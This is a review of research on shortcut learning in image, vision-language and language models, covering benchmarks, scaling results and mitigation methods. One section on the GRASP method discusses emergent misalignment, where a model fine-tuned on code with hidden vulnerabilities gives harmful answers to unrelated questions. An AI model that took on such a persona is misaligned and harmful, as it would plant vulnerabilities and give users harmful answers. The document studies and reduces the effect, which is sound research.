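The table gives rank correlations between model size and accuracy. A value of 1 would mean that the models fall in the same order by size and by accuracy, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

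| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts rather than CelebA's one, the number of parameters doesn't predict worst-group accuracy (WGA) at all. ImageNet accuracy also predicts it poorly, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had WGAs of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

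### Changing only the size of the model

Larger models also tend to be newer and to have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models, drawn from 11 sets, that differ only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA, its WGA was lower in 16 pairs and 0.6 points lower on average. On UrbanCars, its WGA was higher in 12 pairs, lower in 13 and the same in one, and 4.2 points lower on average.

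The −4.2 comes entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two families trained on a Google collection called WebLI, so I wouldn't read it as evidence that larger models generally do worse. Their nine pairs lost about 15 points on average, while the other 17 pairs gained 1.5. Even within one set, WGA can vary widely. The four CLIP models trained on the LAION-2B collection scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% in order of size. Three SigLIP 2 models scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%.

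Sampling error can't explain jumps of this size. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests 125 test images per group and a standard error of at most 4.5 points. A preference for one class might explain some of the jumps, because zero-shot classification has no step that balances the classes. If the "urban" captions happen to match most pictures slightly better, the model will misclassify many country cars whatever the background, and WGA will be low even if the model uses no shortcut.

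Model size correlated positively with accuracy in every subgroup, but the correlation was weaker when the context was misleading: 0.52 for cars whose background and accompanying object both matched the label, 0.49 where only the background was misleading, 0.25 where only the object was, and 0.16 where both were. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models mostly get better at exploiting context. If that were the main effect, larger models should do worse where both cues are misleading, but the correlation there is still slightly positive.

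The study covers only public models and two shortcut benchmarks, a limitation noted in the paper. The results also depend on how the captions are worded. With 80 caption templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars WGA rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is weak but unlikely to be chance with 194 models. The correlation with data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

### More data or better data?

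Sarridis and colleagues argue that the quality of the pretraining data matters as well as the quantity. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection of about two billion captioned images, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone.

That claim is too strong because the two averages cover different models. The MobileCLIP2 family comes from the same researchers as DFNDR-2B, and its six models average 80.1%, so the architecture and training method could explain part of the gap. The CommonCrawl models' scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B allow a closer comparison because they come from the same source and are the same scale, but only DataComp-1B is filtered. Models trained on each average 62.0%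 on UrbanCars, although those trained on the filtered data score 23 points higher on ImageNet and 28 points higher on CelebA.

CommonPool comes in four sizes, all unfiltered, so it also gives some idea of what quantity does by itself.

| Images in CommonPool | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
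| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

WGA on UrbanCars rises as models get better at recognising ordinary objects, then levels off. The correlation of 0.41 is probably partly due to very weak models, which fail on UrbanCars because they fail on nearly everything. The models in different rows may also differ in more than their data.

An earlier paper, *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), found that the gap between average accuracy and WGA stayed the same or widened as models and their pretraining data grew. It tested CLIP models on Waterbirds and language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on MultiNLI and CivilComments, again without training on the task.

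The two studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Setlur and colleagues look at the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, while Sarridis and colleagues look at worst-group accuracy itself. If more data raised average accuracy from 80% to 90% and worst-group accuracy from 50% to 60%, the gap would stay at 30 points, so only Sarridis and colleagues would report an improvement, of ten points. The studies also plotted scaling on different benchmarks. Their results on whether a larger model helps are much closer, except on CelebA, where Setlur and colleagues did not plot zero-shot accuracy against scale.

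### Models that recognise the shortcut better than the label

Setlur and colleagues also asked the same models to identify the shortcut instead of the label, for example whether the background was land or water. The table compares WGA on the two tasks, with a large CLIP transformer for the images and Llama 2 for the text. The last column is for linear heads they trained on biased data with ERM.

| Dataset | Label, zero-shot | Shortcut, zero-shot | Label, ERM head |
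|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 59.4% | 90.6% | 70.7% |
| CelebA | 77.7% | 95.0% | 54.8% |
| CivilComments | 59.3% | 86.7% | 61.4% |
| MultiNLI | 76.5% | 92.4% | 67.3% |

The models identified the shortcut accurately in every group, and larger models were more accurate. Zero-shot models outperformed ERM models on two of these four datasets, including by 23 points on CelebA, although the paper's summary states that they are no better on such data.

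Telling the model to ignore the shortcut raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on CelebA and by 2 points or less on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but lowered it by 6 points on CivilComments. Giving a language model 128 labelled examples in its prompt left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged on CivilComments and lowered it on MultiNLI, though average accuracy improved.

### How captions can teach a shortcut

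Setlur and colleagues offer a theory of why scale might not help. Each image has a label $y$ and a shortcut $c$, both $+1$ or $-1$, and $c$ equals $y$ with probability $p$. The image contains a core feature $x_r$, which is $y$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_r^2$, and a spurious feature $x_c$, which equals $c$. Two captions describe the label and two describe the shortcut. For Waterbirds, these could be "waterbird" and "landbird" for the label, and "water" and "land" for the shortcut.

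Pretraining gives each image a vector $\phi(x)$ and each caption a vector $\omega(t)$, and minimizes

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{matching}}\big[\phi(x)^\top\omega(t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[(\phi(x)^\top\omega(t))^2\big].$$

The first term rewards similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and the second penalizes overlap between the vectors of images and captions paired at random. This is a version of contrastive learning, the method behind CLIP.

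When $p$ is close to 1, the images captioned "waterbird" and the images captioned "water" are nearly the same images. Training therefore gives the two captions nearly the same vector. In the simplest version of the theorem they are identical, at $(1, 1)$, while "landbird" and "land" share the vector $(1, -1)$. The image features, meanwhile, favour the shortcut because it is less noisy. Images that share a caption are more alike in $x_c$ than in $x_r$, so $x_c$ is more useful for grouping them. The best pair of image features is

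$$\phi_1 = \frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+1}}\,x_r - \sin\theta\, x_c, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+1}}\,x_r + \cos\theta\, x_c,$$

where the angle $\theta$ shrinks as the core feature gets noisier.

The model classifies an image by checking whether the image matches $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$ better, which depends only on the sign of $\phi_2$. Classifying the background uses the same two vectors, so it gives the same answer. For a waterbird on land, at least one answer must be wrong.

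Suppose $\sigma_r = 1$ and $\theta = 0.3$. Then $\phi_2 \approx 0.21\,x_r + 0.96\,x_c$. A waterbird on land has $x_c = -1$, so the model classifies it correctly only if $x_r$ is above about 4.6. Since $x_r$ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, that happens in about 2 of every 10,000 such images, and in the rest the model's output matches the background.

The theorem assumes unlimited pretraining data, so a lower $p$ would help but more data with the same correlation would not. This might reconcile the two studies if some of the larger or better-curated collections have weaker correlations, but Sarridis and colleagues didn't measure them in the pretraining data. The theory also underestimates real models. It predicts a WGA below 50%, but CLIP reached 59% on Waterbirds, so its text encoder evidently distinguishes "waterbird" from "water" to some extent.

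### Shortcuts that come from the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) directly varied the correlation between shortcuts and image content in the pretraining data. The shortcuts are barely visible traces that cameras and image processing, such as JPEG compression, leave in the pixels. These traces correlate with content because people photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

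Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training images, assigning each class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. A chosen share of the images got the settings of their class, and the rest got random ones. As that share rose, a ResNet-50 trained on the images encoded the JPEG settings more strongly, and the settings interfered more with its recognition of objects. When the settings correlated strongly with class, accuracy on ordinary images fell. The network also became more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not manipulated, including those of the camera's make.

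A similar effect occurred with CLIP's training method. The experiment used three equal sets of 6.4 million LAION images that differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with topics. Training on the set with the strongest correlation produced the most interference and the least accurate recognition.

The correlations in ordinary datasets are much weaker, but a larger dataset can have stronger ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between JPEG settings and class is 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. For all four architectures tested, the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k encoded the traces more strongly and was more easily distracted by them. The training recipes also differed slightly, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. In Ghosal and colleagues' tests, pretraining on ImageNet-21k greatly improved WGA on Waterbirds, so more pretraining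 data can apparently reduce reliance on one shortcut and increase reliance on another.

The DINO networks, which train on images without labels or captions, were less sensitive to the traces but not immune. Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer to pretrained networks and trained it to make the JPEG settings hard for a classifier to predict. This worked quite well for most of the networks. It also reduced sensitivity to other traces, and ordinary accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images often improved, especially for the most sensitive networks, though it sometimes fell for DINOv2.

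### Fine-tuning larger networks

Zero-shot tests leave out the biased data that most people fine-tune on. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 for images and five of BERT for text, from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, on the four standard benchmarks. Within each family, every size had the same pretraining data, so differences between sizes can't be due to larger models having seen more data.

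Larger networks had higher worst-group accuracy (WGA) only if training also balanced the classes suitably. The gain from size was then up to 12 points for networks that fitted their training data perfectly and up to 40 points for networks that didn't. BERT didn't fit the MultiNLI training data perfectly, and MultiNLI has equal classes to begin with. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, extra size made no difference or lowered WGA, most severely on CivilComments.

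Balancing the classes needs only the ordinary labels, so nobody has to know the shortcut. But the details matter a lot. One method draws examples of the rarer class more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, WGA then collapsed as training went on, probably because the network saw the few minority examples so often that it memorized them. (Giving the rarer class more weight in the loss had the same effect.)

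Another method discards examples of the larger class until both classes are the same size. This worked well on CelebA, where the rare group, blond men, is in the smaller class and so loses no examples. On Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so balancing cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, discarding some examples from the larger class and then sampling the smaller class more often. For the base-sized networks, the combination gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while discarding alone was best on CelebA (74.1%).

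These results may explain why earlier studies disagreed about the effect of model size. An earlier study of pretrained ResNets didn't balance the classes and found that larger networks were no worse. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated it with balancing, larger ResNets did clearly better on Waterbirds, both with a linear probe on the frozen network and after full fine-tuning. On CelebA, balancing raised WGA at every size but didn't make larger ResNets better than smaller ones. All these networks are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in models with billions of parameters.

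### Tests on ordinary photographs

Waterbirds and UrbanCars paste cut-out objects onto new backgrounds, so their images may differ from pretraining images in ways besides the background. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of animals in their usual surroundings and in plausible but unusual ones. Every kind of CLIP model they tested was less accurate in the unusual surroundings. Larger models and better pretraining data reduced the problem, although Wang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective itself adds no robustness.

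It is unclear how much of the drop is due to backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that, for the models it tested, reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause. *From What to How* (2025) provides separate evidence that size helps. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing images of a class from misleading images associated with that class.

Reliance on shortcuts may depend more on the data than on the choice of network. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 pretrained models on images with and without the usual shortcuts for each class. The classes that lost the most accuracy without their shortcuts tended to be the same across models.

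Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in large vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o then proposed misleading cues that might explain its errors, and human annotators kept 194 cases. A typical cue is an umbrella in sunshine, which may lead a model to answer that it is raining.

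To check each case, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The table shows some of the 15 models they then tested.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
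| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8% | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The benchmark consists of questions that a strong model had already got wrong, so it is less surprising that all 15 models did worse than guessing on the original pictures. This selection almost guaranteed a low score for GPT-4o, which got 15.3%. The generated pictures give a fairer comparison. On these, the larger Llama and Qwen models did no better than the smaller ones, while GPT-4o did far better than GPT-4o mini.

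Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others. In the table, "new shortcuts" refers to original pictures with a type of shortcut that was not in the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 11B, new shortcuts | Llama 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen 7B, new shortcuts | Qwen 7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
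| Original pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on shortcuts that the models had never trained on. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models can learn a general skill of ignoring misleading cues. I'm not sure the skill is that general. In every generated picture the cue points to a wrong answer, so a model could also do well by learning to avoid whichever answer the most obvious cue suggests. That habit would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and both models did lose 14 to 17 points on them. The test is also small, with about 25 original pictures in each held-out set.

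### Newer models

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL on photographs edited to contradict what such scenes usually contain. The table gives accuracy on the edited photographs, with accuracy on the originals in brackets where the study reports it.

| Question | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
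| Is an object present? | 57.7% (97.1%) | 62.3% (88.8%) | 31.9% | 74.4% |
| Counting | 15.1% (93.2%) | 19.5% (84.1%) | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Fashion | 44.3% (67.8%) | 42.6% (55.5%) | 32.5% | 27.3% |
| Industry | 85.1% (72.6%) | 67.3% (77.7%) | 51.7% | 53.6% |
| Medical | 31.5% (60.8%) | 41.5% (47.6%) | 27.2% | 33.1% |

The effect is clearest in counting questions. On the edited pictures, 84.5% of GPT-5's answers were wrong but would have been right for a usual scene, and only 0.4% were wrong in some other way. Some of these errors may be failures to notice a small edit, in which case the usual answer is a sensible guess. The larger Qwen model was far better than the smaller one at deciding whether an object was present, but the two scored within six points of each other on the other four kinds of question.

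The problem also persists in other recent tests, though they differ on how large it is. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that some newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL, could be more susceptible to misleading context than older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT. It suggests larger training sets as the cause, but these models differ in many other ways. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B still make errors caused by backgrounds. Further training to suppress answers based on the background alone reduced these errors.

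*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions with the pictures and sound removed, leaving only the text. The models scored 9 to 23 points above the 25% expected from guessing, with proprietary models slightly less above it than open ones. With the pictures and sound included, the models scored roughly 45 to 55 points above guessing, so textual shortcuts account for a minority of their performance.

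GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. These results show that very capable models still relied on shortcuts, but we can't tell from them how much the newest models do.

### What larger models represent and what they use

Much of this evidence is consistent with the idea that scale improves what a model represents more reliably than it changes what the model uses by default. Setlur and colleagues tested the two separately. The zero-shot gap on Waterbirds didn't shrink as CLIP models grew, but when the researchers froze the same models and trained linear heads with Group DRO, WGA rose with scale on both Waterbirds and CelebA. So the larger models had better features for the task, but the zero-shot classifier didn't make good use of them. Izmailov and colleagues' results with rebalanced heads also support this interpretation.

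The same separation appears in Setlur and colleagues' theory, although they describe the core and spurious features as almost fully coupled. In the two-feature solution above, a linear head can undo the coupling completely:

$$\cos\theta\,\phi_1 + \sin\theta\,\phi_2 = \frac{x_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+1}}.$$

The result contains only the core feature, so a new head could classify the waterbirds on land with accuracy limited mainly by the noise in that feature. The zero-shot classifier gets nearly all of them wrong because the caption vectors give it only $\phi_2$.

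Fine-tuning can also reduce the benefit of a larger pretraining set. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were less vulnerable to shortcuts than networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, but lost part of this advantage when fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

The evidence is less direct for models that answer in words. *MM-SpuBench* (2024) tests whether a model can pick the feature that would best identify an object from one core feature and three spurious ones. Within the Claude 3 family, scores rose from 52.1% for the smallest model to 74.8% and 77.2% for the larger two. But as Yang and colleagues point out, the feature a model picks here may not be the one it uses to recognise the object.

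Their own prompting test comes closer to measuring use. They asked GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them. Its accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original pictures and from 42.9% to 58.1% on the generated ones, without changes to its weights. GPT-4o could therefore extract the right answer from some of the pictures it had misread, although many errors remained. Asking it only to reason step by step raised accuracy on the original pictures to just 25.0%.

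## Do language models still learn shortcuts when they are fine-tuned?

Language models still learn shortcuts when fine-tuned on biased data, even if they could already do the task. Pretraining helps them learn from examples where a shortcut fails, and early results made this benefit look like more general robustness.

### Learning from a few exceptions

Ravuru and Srivastava found that MultiNLI contains several shortcuts besides negation words. One of the best known is word overlap. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. The test set HANS breaks this rule with pairs such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several networks on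 MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. They also fine-tuned networks on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and tested them on PAWS. Questions made of the same words usually mean the same thing in QQP, but PAWS breaks that rule by swapping words around.

| Network | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
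| BERT-Base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-Large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS well above chance, and larger models with more pretraining did better. It made little difference on PAWS.

MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 that break the overlap rule completely. To find out whether the models had learned from pairs like these, Tu and colleagues took the pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first and removed those with the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than networks without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't lower their scores.

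The exceptions also took longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. PAWS is harder than HANS. QQP has only 247 exceptions of the right kind, and even models trained directly on nearly 12,000 PAWS examples struggled to reach 90% accuracy. With the same number of HANS examples, they quickly reached 100%.

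Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining doesn't enable models to extrapolate seems to contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues because the two groups use "extrapolate" differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mean handling inputs with a property that the fine-tuning data lack, such as darkness. Tu and colleagues study word overlap, which occurs throughout MultiNLI. Once the examples with high overlap but no entailment are removed, fine-tuning teaches the model to rely on overlap.

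### The same problem in newer models

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to distinguish attorneys' biographies from paralegals'. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The test set reversed these proportions. The table gives the average AUC. A value below 0.5 means that a model ranks the two classes in the wrong order more often than not.

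| Input at test time | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on biased data | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography as written | 0.762 | 0.378 | 0.945 |
| Average over a male and a female version | 0.792 | 0.945 | – |

On the original biographies, fine-tuning on biased data was much worse than no fine-tuning. Matton and colleagues then used another language model to rewrite each biography for the other gender, and averaged the classifier's predictions over the two versions. This cancels the effect of gender on the ranking. The biased models then did as well as the ones trained on balanced data, with no change to their weights.

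They also did much better than the models without fine-tuning (0.945 against 0.792). They had therefore learned about occupations as well as gender from the biased data, and these results show no sign of the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. In Matton and colleagues' theory, an ideal classifier trained on such data adds two terms, one for the job details and one for gender. With a 95% correlation, the gender term is $\pm\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx \pm 2.94$, the same as the background's weight in the earlier example with birds. This term can outweigh the job details, but the classifier still uses them.

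A weaker correlation lowered scores much less. When the correlation was 75%, the fine-tuned models scored 0.837 on a test set where it was reversed. Models without fine-tuning scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on every version of the test.

When two rules both fit every training example, the model's choice between them can be close to arbitrary. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 200 arithmetic examples in which the answer is both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2, as when 5 and 9 give 7. After fine-tuning on these examples, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of new pairs and the second on 34.7%. Gao and colleagues then added a training objective based on written descriptions of the right rule and the wrong one, which raised accuracy to at least 96%, whichever rule they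 chose as the right one.

### Removing part of the weight change

If fine-tuning adds a shortcut to a model that already has the core feature, removing part of what fine-tuning added might get rid of the shortcut. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) tried this on three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on CivilComments, MultiNLI, QQP and FEVER, a fact-checking task in which the shortcut is overlap between a claim and the evidence.

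For each weight matrix, they subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it. They then apply singular value decomposition, which writes this change as a sum of simple components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each component responds to one pattern in its input, $v_i$, and adds one pattern to the output, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength, and the components run from strongest to weakest. For example, the change

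$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has two components, one of strength 3 that acts on the first input and one of strength 1 that acts on the second. Keeping only the stronger one replaces the 1 with a 0. Sun and Troitskii keep the strongest components, add them back to the original weights and test the model without any more training.

This reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups for all 12 combinations of model and task, while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. Sun and Troitskii describe the reduction on CivilComments as up to fivefold, but the largest reduction they list within that accuracy loss is 68%, or about threefold. The smallest is 23%, on MultiNLI. These are best cases, because Sun and Troitskii report the results for whichever cut-off reduced the gap most in each combination.

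Three control tests suggest that the order of the components matters. Keeping the weakest components instead made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. The third control was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a correction with only a few components. Models trained with LoRA had about the same gap as fully fine-tuned ones at similar accuracy, so having few components isn't enough by itself to shrink the gap.

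In another experiment, Sun and Troitskii put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in the training set, then tested on reviews where the marker was equally common in both classes. The smallest model classified about 88% of these correctly before fine-tuning and 51% afterwards, with a gap of 83 points between groups. They describe the marker as the only signal that fine-tuning could learn, but the reviews still expressed opinions that the model could identify before fine-tuning, so the perfect shortcut overrode a skill it already had.

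In this case, keeping only 5% of the components brought accuracy back to 87% and nearly closed the gap by undoing most of the fine-tuning. Undoing fine-tuning may also explain part of the improvement on the other tasks, where the best results came from keeping 5% to 20% of the components, although about three quarters are needed to account for 90% of the squared size of the change. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't tell whether their method selectively removes the shortcut or partly restores the original model, and they call their evidence preliminary.

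### Blocking one direction during training

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, intervene during training instead. Their method, GRASP, is based on a causal account of the shortcut, in which whoever assembles a dataset determines both the task and incidental properties that the examples share, such as a tone or political slant. Fine-tuning can't separate the two, so the model learns both and may show the incidental property on unrelated inputs.

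The main example Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The training code came from a prompt that asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer might write them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the model learned this persona along with the task. They cite a control by Betley and colleagues in which the same insecure code, framed as educational, didn't cause the misalignment.

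GRASP looks for the persona without labels. It assumes that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, whereas the task pushes them in many directions, because there are many kinds of vulnerability. The strongest singular component of the weight change should then be the persona. Call that component's output and input directions $u_1$ and $v_1$. To measure how well they match the persona's own two directions, take the cosine of the angle between each pair, ignore the signs and multiply the two cosines. The result, $m$, is 1 for a perfect match. For a large dataset, and up to a small error,

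$$m \ge 1 - \frac{2q}{\sqrt{r}},$$

where $q$ is the strength of the task's average push divided by the strength of the persona's, and $r$ is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the task's push is half as strong as the persona's and spreads over 25 directions, the bound is 0.8. If it uses only one direction, the bound is 0, which guarantees nothing.

The full method has three steps.

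1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. Record $u_1$ and $v_1$ for each weight matrix, then discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune again from the pretrained weights, and at every step remove the recorded direction from the gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u_1v_1^\top\rangle\, u_1v_1^\top.$$

For example, if $u_1$ and $v_1$ both pick out the first coordinate, this sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. Fine-tuning then preserves the model's existing use of that direction but can hardly add to it.

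The table compares GRASP with ordinary fine-tuning on three datasets. For the first two, the side effect is the share of misaligned answers to general questions. For the third, it is the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics. Task performance on the code dataset is the share of completions that contain a vulnerability, and on the other two it is a score out of 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Side effect, ordinary | Side effect, GRASP | Task, ordinary | Task, GRASP |
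|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts from Reddit | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The insecure-code result is the strongest. The 4.0% for ordinary fine-tuning excludes incoherent answers. Including them raises it to 59.1%, while GRASP stays at 0.0%. On the medical data, the improvement is from roughly 20 misaligned answers to 4. An alternative that deleted the same direction from the model's activations at test time reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18. This supports blocking new reliance on the concept instead of deleting it.

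The political result is more mixed. The probability of a right-leaning answer was 33.6% before fine-tuning, so GRASP prevented just over half of the drift. GRASP reduced the harm from fine-tuning, but the pretrained model scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice, well above both fine-tuned versions, so on this measure it would have been better not to fine-tune.

These shortcuts also differ from the one in Waterbirds. The persona is present in every insecure-code example, so it doesn't help predict which of several labels is right, and there are no minority groups to test. So the results don't show how well GRASP would do on the group benchmarks.

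GRASP also differs from Sun and Troitskii's method in which part of the weight change it treats as the shortcut. GRASP blocks the strongest component, whereas Sun and Troitskii keep the strongest and discard the weak ones. Both could be right, because a persona shared by every example should leave a stronger trace than a cue that is only sometimes useful, and because GRASP analyses LoRA updates while the other method works on full fine-tuning. But neither paper tests the other's method, so anyone with a new dataset would have to find out whether the shortcut is in the strong or the weak components.

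Both methods assume that the model already has the features the task needs, or will learn them from ordinary fine-tuning, and that the problem is its extra reliance on the shortcut, so neither tries to make it learn more varied features. Matton and colleagues' results on biographies are good evidence for this assumption in one case, because the biased models had learned the occupations well.

### Shortcuts that come from pretraining

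Undoing part of the fine-tuning can't remove a shortcut that the model had before fine-tuning. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, study such shortcuts using PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In the commonsense version, the puzzles agree with what people know about the world. The other two versions keep the same logic but change the terms. The anti-sense version swaps terms so that the puzzles contradict that knowledge, and the nonsense version replaces them with random strings.

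Their remedy is to replace the terms in each puzzle with randomly chosen capital letters, both in fine-tuning and at test time. GPT-4o-mini makes the replacements, and Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, learns to solve the resulting puzzles. The table shows accuracy when the models answer without writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Commonsense | Anti-sense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
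| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 85.0% | 67.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 100 ordinary examples | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, full ordinary training set | 100% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 100 examples with letters | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, full training set with letters | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

GPT-4o scored 18 points lower when the puzzles contradicted common sense, so its answers depended partly on world knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning used only puzzles that agreed with common sense, where this shortcut works, and adding more of them didn't improve results on the puzzles that contradicted it. Replacing the terms with letters removed the shortcut, so the model had to rely on the logic.

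The evidence for inherited shortcuts is weaker on the second benchmark, CLadder, which tests causal reasoning. GPT-4o scored about 56% on all three versions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so it showed little skill that a shortcut could distort. With the full training set and written-out reasoning, the letters gave no clear advantage, but they helped with only 100 examples.

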